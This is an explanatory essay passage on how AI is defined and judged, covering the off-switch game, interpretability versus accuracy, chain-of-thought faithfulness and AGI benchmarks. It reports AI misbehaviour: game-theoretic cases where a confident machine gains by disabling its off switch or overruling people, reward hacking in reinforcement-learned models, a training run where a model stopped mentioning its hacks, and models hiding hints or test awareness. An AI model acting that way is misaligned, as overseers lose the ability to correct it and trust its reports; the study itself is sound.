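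Waiting is best because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. The machine loses nothing by being switched off, since it judges outcomes by the person's utility. Waiting is better only because the person's decision provides information, like the doctor's second test. If people pressed switches at random, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

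The advantage of waiting disappears if the machine is certain. A machine that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 from waiting for a rational person to decide. If it thinks the person might press the switch by mistake, it expects less than 10 from waiting, so it has a reason to disable the switch. It has this reason even if it is wrong and the action is really worth −20.

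People also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of waiting for any beliefs and error rates. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This reaches zero when e is 3/7, or about 43%. Beyond that point the machine does better to switch itself off, which is harmless. A fairly confident machine is more worrying. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the machine should overrule anyone who errs more than about 18% of the time. Sometimes that is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a machine that wrongly judged adults to be no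 more reliable than toddlers would overrule them too.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people with limited rationality, proving that the machine must be uncertain to leave its switch alone. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine becomes less useful when it is much less sure than the evidence justifies, especially if it has many options. Such a machine keeps asking about things it could have settled itself. They acknowledge that the person is the only source of information in their game. If the machine could find out more elsewhere, it might do best to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

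### Whose preferences, and when?

The game assumes one person with settled preferences, and much of the criticism concerns what happens when that assumption fails. If an action is worth +10 to one neighbour and −20 to another, they will give the machine opposite answers even if both are rational and well informed, and the outcome depends on who holds the switch. Adding the utilities gives −10, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures each person's utility on a separate scale, so the sum has no clear meaning. Russell treats this as an open research question. The conflict is not specific to his approach, because a builder who writes down a fixed objective also decides whose wishes count, usually without saying so.

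Preferences also change, and a machine that aims to satisfy them could change them to make them easier to satisfy. Russell suspects that recommendation systems already steer users towards tastes that make their clicks more predictable. A machine told to serve only the preferences people have now would ignore someone who later changed their mind for good reasons. Neither Russell nor his critics have a general rule for telling such changes from those caused by a machine's steering.

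A wrong model of the person causes problems even when only one person is involved. In the original example, a machine that believes the person errs 5% of the time expects asking to be worth 5.3, but if the person actually errs half the time, asking is worth −1. If the machine makes the reverse mistake, it switches itself off when asking would have been worth 5.3. People are hard to model, and Russell describes them in his slides for the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017) as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". The usual remedy is to have the machine consider many possible models of the person, but it can still draw the wrong conclusions if none of them is close to the truth.

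In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2022) objects to the whole rational approach. She argues that it treats an intelligent system as an individual choosing the best means to given ends, while much human behaviour comes from habit, social convention and relations of power. She draws on feminist theory and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity depends on their relationships with others. On this view, the right action depends on the people and situation involved, and builders cannot define it in advance as a quantity to maximise.

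Dignum and Russell agree on part of this objection, since her remark that nobody completely knows the utility function is also his starting point. Her stronger point is that an assistance game still treats preferences as belonging to individuals and doesn't address who gets to own the machine or press the switch. But she offers builders little to work with, and says herself that there are no simple models. She quotes a rule proposed in medical ethics that breaching a principle is justifiable if it is more likely to enhance communal relationships. A builder who turned that rule into a score would face the same problem as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, where community well-being was the hardest thing to measure.

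### Do the other definitions avoid the problem?

A system that only imitates people gains nothing from a loophole that people don't use. Consistent with this, Thaman found that DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, exploited flaws in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same pretrained model by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so these results are strong evidence of a link between reinforcement learning and exploiting flaws, but they don't isolate the cause.

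Imitation has a different problem, because a machine that imitates people also copies their faults. Dignum cites research showing that machine learning perpetuates unjust patterns in historical data. If a bank's staff used to refuse reliable borrowers from a certain district, a program that predicts their decisions perfectly will refuse those borrowers too. Choosing better people to imitate requires deciding what counts as better, which is what the objective was supposed to specify. Goodhart's law can also apply once resemblance to people becomes a target. In the San Diego Turing tests, the persona given to GPT-4.5 made it seem more human without making it more capable.

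A program that only draws valid conclusions does not maximise a score, but its conclusions depend on its premises. Suppose its premises are that the car must take the safest available option and that the safest option is to stay in the garage. The program correctly concludes that the car must stay in the garage. To get a more useful answer, somebody has to add a premise about how much risk a journey is worth, which the car's objective also left out.

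## Must a more effective machine be harder to understand?

The car that stayed in the garage had a faulty premise about taking the safest option, which anyone who read its premises could find and change. If a neural network trained to drive had kept the car there, its builders could have printed out every parameter without finding the reason.

Each of the four definitions of AI covers some systems that a person can understand and some that nobody can. Cases like those above have led to a common claim that AI systems built on logic are transparent but weak, while systems that maximise an objective are strong but opaque. If this were true, anyone who defined AI as acting rationally would have to give up on understanding the result. People who make this claim confuse the definition of success with the method of building a system and the difficulty of its task.

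| Definition | Easy to follow | Hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Acting humanly | ELIZA, which matches keywords | GPT-4.5 with its slang-using persona |
| Thinking humanly | The General Problem Solver | Centaur |
| Thinking rationally | The five-step proof that Tim can fly | The 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Acting rationally | The doctor who treats if the illness has the higher expected cost | AlphaGo Zero |

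A rational agent can therefore be a single comparison, and a program that imitates people can be a network with 70 billion parameters. How a system is built affects how hard it is to understand more than the definition does, since three of the four systems on the right are neural networks. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hard to follow only because it is long. A patient person could check that each step is a valid inference, but reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 15 months.

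The systems on the right do far more than those on the left, but they also take on harder tasks, so the table can't show whether making a system easier to understand makes it less effective. Answering that requires comparing both kinds of system on the same task, and statisticians have been arguing over such comparisons for 25 years.

### Breiman's case for opaque models

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his profession into two cultures. Members of the larger one assume that a certain kind of random process produced the data, then estimate its details. They might assume, for instance, that each extra year of age adds a fixed amount to a patient's risk, and then estimate that amount. Members of the other culture treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman thought statisticians' almost exclusive commitment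 to the first approach had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

Breiman's best-known algorithm is the random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. The program grows hundreds of trees, each from a random sample of the cases, and considers only a random selection of the variables when choosing each question. It then takes the trees' most common prediction. Because the trees make different mistakes, this is usually more accurate than any single tree's prediction. A person can read a single tree but not hundreds at once, and Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

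One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. An earlier analyst had chosen four of the 19 variables as important and put them into a logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated the selection on 500 random resamples of the data, and none of the four variables was selected in more than 60% of them. The logistic regression was wrong about 20% of the time with those four variables and 17.4% with all 19, while a random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time.

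With so few patients, the forest's advantage over the full formula amounts to about eight people. The four-variable formula's result is more striking, because predicting that every patient would survive would have been wrong only 21% of the time. The formula was easy to read, but a doctor would have learned little from it about who dies of hepatitis.

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well but differ in which variables they treat as important. Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He preferred to learn from the most accurate model available, even indirectly. With a random forest, he scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became, which showed how much the forest relied on that variable.

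By the time of *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021), the division had largely faded, mainly because data modellers had adopted algorithmic methods. The paper calls it simplistic to say that "Breiman won", because the same developments also showed the limits of putting prediction first.

### Rudin's reply and the COMPAS score

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that complicated models often have no significant advantage over simpler ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of arrests. As an example of the myth, she reproduces a chart from the American defence research agency DARPA in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no units,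 and it is not based on data.

Her main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A company sells it and keeps the formula secret. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of rules found by CORELS, an algorithm that searches through possible rule lists and can prove that no other list of the permitted form would do better on its data:

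1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got a similar result in 2018 with a different simple model, using records from Broward County, Florida. Their formula used only age and the number of previous convictions and was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. About 45% of the people in those records were arrested again, so someone who always predicted no arrest would have been right about 55% of the time.

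A short list also reduces the chance of data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The list may well be unfair, but people can argue about exactly which parts are unfair. A defendant could object, for example, to the first rule, which predicts an arrest for a young man with a clean record and changes its prediction on his 21st birthday.

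The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is either too complicated to understand or secret, and COMPAS is secret, but its formula might be fairly simple. Her better evidence is that interpretable models predict re-arrest about as well as standard machine learning methods, including complicated ones, however researchers define re-arrest. Perhaps the records don't contain enough information for any model to do much better. That would still support her advice, because a court would gain nothing by accepting a model it can't read.

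Rudin also describes a project in which understanding the models improved their accuracy. She and her colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some about cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance far more by reading their models, noticing errors and false assumptions in the data, and correcting them. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset does not measure this improvement.

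She draws the opposite lesson from the Rashomon effect. If many models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that one of them is simple enough to read. Breiman's warning still applies to a simple model, since a judge can follow how the three rules reach a prediction without learning why people commit crimes. Finding such a model also takes effort, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never try to find one. It attributes this partly to the field's origins in tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a few wrong answers do little harm.

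### How large is the gap?

Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on tables of data. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven types of generalised additive model against seven standard machine learning methods on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model draws one curve for each variable and adds up their heights, so a person can see from the age curve how much age contributes at 30 or 60. The differences in accuracy can be tiny. When researchers at Microsoft predicted from census records which people had high incomes, their additive model ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 92.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

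A new kind of opaque model may have reopened a gap. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in January 2025, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It beat the previous best methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. But its developers rescaled the scores so that the worst method on each table got 0 and the best got 1. The rescaled scores show which method did best, but not whether its lead was large enough to matter to a hospital or a bank.

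Images are harder for interpretable models because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches it has learned from other photographs, and shows which ones it matched, such as two similar wings. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. In 2024 Jon Donnelly and colleagues simplified Mirai, a network that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms, so that its score depended only on differences between the left and right breasts. For cancers within a year, the simplified version ranked a patient who developed cancer above one who did not 79% of the time, compared with 84% for Mirai, which is a real loss for a screening programme. Both interpretable models still use a neural network to turn pixels into something they can compare,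 so a person can follow only the last part of the process.

For text, much depends on the task. Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2025) made a language model score each passage on a list of named concepts and then classify it by adding up the scores. This was about as accurate as an ordinary network at sorting reviews and news stories. Writing text is much harder to make interpretable. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried in 2025 by training small language models in which nearly all the connections were set to zero. They could then trace how a model closes a quotation in computer code with the right mark:

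1. One channel in the network records single quotation marks and another records double ones.
2. Two neurons combine these into a signal for any quotation mark and a signal for which kind it is.
3. At the end of the quotation, the network looks back to the opening mark and copies its kind.
4. The network predicts the same mark again.

This fully explains a real ability, but a very small one. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Removing more connections made a model easier to understand but less capable. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models understandable beyond tens of millions of active connections, while large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

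The gap seems to depend largely on whether people choose the useful features or a network learns them. People have already chosen most of the features in a table by deciding what to record. With images and text, the network has to learn the features, which need not match any concept that people have a word for.

### What counts as understanding a machine

Different definitions of AI also encourage different ideas of what it means to understand a machine. Someone who wants a machine to reason correctly can ask for a proof and check it. MYCIN's answers to "WHY" were a modest version of this. Someone who wants a machine to think as people do will look for a process like ours, as Newell and Simon did when they compared their program's trace with a student's remarks. By this standard, a machine could be easy to understand because it makes the same mistakes people do.

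If the aim is only to act like a person, people may become familiar with the machine without understanding it. They can often guess what a chatbot will say next, much as they can with an acquaintance. But the persona in the Turing tests made GPT-4.5 more familiar without giving anyone a better idea of how it worked. If the aim is to act rationally, a record of good results may be enough to justify trusting the machine. AlphaGo Zero's record against earlier versions of AlphaGo was a good reason to expect it to beat them again, even for someone who couldn't follow its play. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, relying on what they had seen happen to patients. This kind of trust is reasonable as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but it is hard to tell from a record alone when they no longer do.

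A post-hoc explanation differs from all of these because it comes from a separate process. Typically, a developer trains a second, simpler model to copy the predictions of the first, and then reads the copy. Rudin objects that the copy can match the first model's predictions while relying on different factors. Journalists at ProPublica, for example, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can partly reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. In that case the scores could still disadvantage Black defendants, but anyone correcting this would need to know which factors were responsible.

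She also argues that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original perfectly could replace it. This goes a little too far, since a summary can leave things out without being false, and a developer looking for faults may find a rough explanation useful. Her argument is stronger for a single decision. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot know whether their case is among the other 10%.

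For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced the answer. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two such maps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "flute". The two maps look nearly the same, so they don't explain how the network used those pixels to reach its answer.

### Written reasoning in language models

The steps a reasoning model writes out seem to be better than a post-hoc explanation. They are at least partly a cause of the answer, since the model produces each new word from all the text so far. But the model also does a great deal of computation for each word that never appears in the text, so the written steps may leave out what determined the answer.

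In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the reason, because nothing else in the question had changed. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was often longer than the reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

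A model can use a hint like this without working anything out, so it can easily leave the hint unmentioned. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks that the models could do only by writing out intermediate steps. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning, even when the researchers asked them to. Written reasoning is therefore more informative about long calculations than about why a model chose one answer over another.

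Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

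According to the model's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs are a fair guide to the amount of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged progress by how often the model used words about hacking would have seen a fall of more than half, even though hacking had increased by about a quarter.

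This was one small run, separate from any production model. But Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. Google cites this episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

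More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve, fewer tasks will require the written steps that Emmons and colleagues relied on.

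### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. For several years the most ambitious groups hoped to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and working out how they interact. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had moved from this aim to practical problems on which it could measure its progress. A year later Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. A complete account has proved difficult, and his team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that isn't mentioned in a model's output and finding out afterwards what caused it.

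*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more successful tools, which translates activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to recover the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair according to how closely the recovered numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

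When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so in its output. In another trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

These descriptions are still post-hoc explanations, and Rudin's objection applies to them. The training does not directly reward true descriptions. A sentence could help the second copy recover the numbers while misleading a human reader, or could include a plausible detail that has no effect on the recovery. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by independent methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main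 safeguard.

Simpler tools can help too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out single neurons in open models and used them to detect harmful text, although researchers had often assumed that a single neuron responds to too many unrelated things to be worth interpreting. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The study also found that most methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it, so someone who tested such a model by asking it questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

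### Proofs that nobody has learned from

Many mathematicians think a powerful AI system can produce a machine-checked proof and still leave something unexplained, even though every step is open to inspection. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies treating those problems as a benchmark, because they see solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

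Their argument resembles Goodhart's law. Solving famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because a solution almost always required a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. If a machine can produce a solution without that process, a solved problem is no longer good evidence that anyone understands more. The signatories worry that a rush of "true/false" statements could crowd out new ideas. They also point out that students learn to do research by working on problems, so a machine that takes over the problems may leave fewer people able to understand its answers.

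The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but replies that what counts as understanding has always changed. He mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what machines produce, as they have with difficult human work.

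He is right that mathematicians have long accepted proofs that no single person has mastered. But people wrote each part of the classification, so at least one person understood each part when it appeared. A machine can produce a proof whose parts no one yet understands. Whether people come to understand it depends on whether anyone wants to interpret it. After AI systems disproved the exponential time hypothesis, two researchers soon found an elementary proof. Few theorems attract that much attention, and a proof can pass every check in Lean without anyone studying it.

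## Do newer tests of machine intelligence use a human or a rational standard?

Solving famous open problems became a poorer measure of understanding once machines could do it. Many AI researchers would rather measure general ability directly. Their usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at about human level on most cognitive tasks, but they disagree about which tasks to include and which humans to compare it with.

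None of the main recent measures requires a machine to pass for a person, but most still rely on people to choose the tasks and decide what score is good enough.

| Measure | What it counts | Source of the tasks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | How many people the system outperforms, and on how wide a range of tasks | Cognitive tasks people do | The median skilled adult, for "competent" |
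| Psychometric profile | Ten mental abilities | Theories and tests of human cognition | A well-educated adult |
| Efficiency of learning | Moves needed to master an unfamiliar game | Games that people find easy | A good first attempt by a person |
| Economic output | Paid work done | The labour market | Human workers |
| Prediction | Probability given to the actual next piece of text | Existing text or code | None |

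Most of these measures are therefore mixtures. They judge results, as a rational standard does, but take their tasks and pass marks from people.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating systems on performance and generality separately. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" system reaches at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system at any level can be narrow or general. Stockfish, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Morris and her colleagues rated the language models of the time as emerging AGI and said no system had reached competent AGI.

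A percentile doesn't show how a system works or whether it resembles a person. It also can't rank systems that outperform all humans, since two chess engines can both beat every human even if one always beats the other. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the framework describes what a good set of tests must be like but doesn't supply one, so two people could apply it to the same model and disagree.

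### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental skills tend to go together in people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

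| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
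| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone asked for yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

This is closer to a human standard of thought than the DeepMind levels are. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and they distrust workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a developer can make up for missing long-term memory by putting months of notes into the model's input. By a rational standard, this would be acceptable if the answers were right. But Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the workaround uses a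 lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, which would count against it under either standard.

The score is also capped. GPT-5 already gets all 10 points for mathematics, so a model that proved theorems no human has proved would score no higher in that subject. The pass mark of 100 is more demanding than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, and many graduates would fall short of that.

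Critics have concentrated on how the ability scores are combined into a total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, yet with equal weights a high score for speed can make up for most of the points such a system loses on memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to adding up the scores. Multiplying them would be the harshest correction, because a single zero would make the total zero, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then tie, which would hide a great deal of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a 90% system with no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. That is the better solution, although it no longer gives a single answer to whether a system is AGI.

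### Buying skill with data

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, arguing that developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task by building in their own knowledge or supplying enough training data. Suppose two programs each solve 80% of a certain kind of puzzle, one after seeing 10 examples and the other after seeing 10 million. The first has learned far more from each example. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Wang's objection that the intelligence shown on fixed tasks may belong to the designers rests on the same idea.

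Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 × 30 coloured cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and each has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

Developers still found a way to give models skill through large amounts of training. A model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the test's number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), which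 the prompt had not mentioned. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that training.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released the third version in March 2026. It replaces puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nobody explains the controls or the goal. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two finish every level without help.

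Ignoring a small bonus for beating people, the score for a level is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the system made and h is the human baseline, the middle result among the people who completed the level. A system that needs 40 moves where the baseline is 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first four and never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%.

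The score measures how many moves a system takes to reach a goal, which is a rational standard, but it uses a human baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that extra moves lower the score steeply but internal computation does not affect it, so a system may think for an hour before each key press. Russell's bounded optimality would count that hour if the delay mattered. The formula also ignores everything the system learned before the game, the experience Chollet most wanted to count. The foundation deals with this indirectly, by keeping the scored games private and making them unlike the public ones.

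At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores do not cover models released since then.

The setup matters because the software around a model can help it solve a game. In the foundation's early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that other researchers had written after studying a few public games. On another game it scored 0% either way. Such software can contain its authors' strategies or merely remove an obstacle, such as an awkward way of keeping notes between moves. The foundation therefore excludes such software from its official scores.

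*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of its benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation says it needs new versions because the gap between humans and AI keeps moving. This resembles Rich and Knight's definition of AI as whatever people currently do better than machines. Tests chosen this way are good at finding weaknesses, but they can't show how machines and people compare overall because they leave out what machines already do well.

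### Doing people's jobs

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't depend on how a system thinks, and it measures something that matters to nearly everyone. But economic output depends on much besides intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, which is an objection to the $100 billion profit threshold for AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. A translation program that is worse than human translators may replace them because it costs a hundredth as much, while a better one may go unused because a law requires a human signature.

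Small changes in wording can also greatly affect experts' forecasts. In surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two dates should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks.

### Human marks on a scale without people

Genewein and colleagues openly combine the human and rational standards. They use Legg and Hutter's scale, which measures reward across all computable environments and doesn't refer to people. But they describe the important points on that scale by comparison with people. AGI is about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010.

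The date is there because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as a system that does no better when people help it. They chose the comparison with experts instead, partly because the other definition might be much harder to meet.

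Legg and Hutter's scale doesn't depend on people, but these thresholds do, because they are based on people's positions on it. Nobody can measure those positions, so in practice anyone who wanted to apply the thresholds would have to compare the system with people directly.

### Prediction as a measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure with no human pass mark. He argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, before any further training.

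Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about what comes next. Suppose a model reads a line of four tokens (words or parts of words) and gives the actual tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Averaging the negative logarithms gives

(ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8 + ln 4) / 4 ≈ 1.39

This is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among four options. If it had given every correct token twice the probability, the perplexity would have been 2.

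overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's results. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, which are usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

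Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a computer can store likely text in fewer bits. Text takes about 1.43 bits per token to store using GPT-3.5's predictions and 1.10 using the last model's. This difference compounds with length, so over 100 tokens the last model gives the actual text a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

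Perplexity combines the two standards. A model gets the best expected score by giving every possible continuation its true probability, which is an ideal of correct inference. But for text that people wrote, this includes predicting their mistakes. Besides the right probability, the doctor needed a way to choose a treatment, which prediction alone does not provide. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) criticizes all definitions based on prediction for this omission and proposes adding the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

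### Using perplexity as a limit

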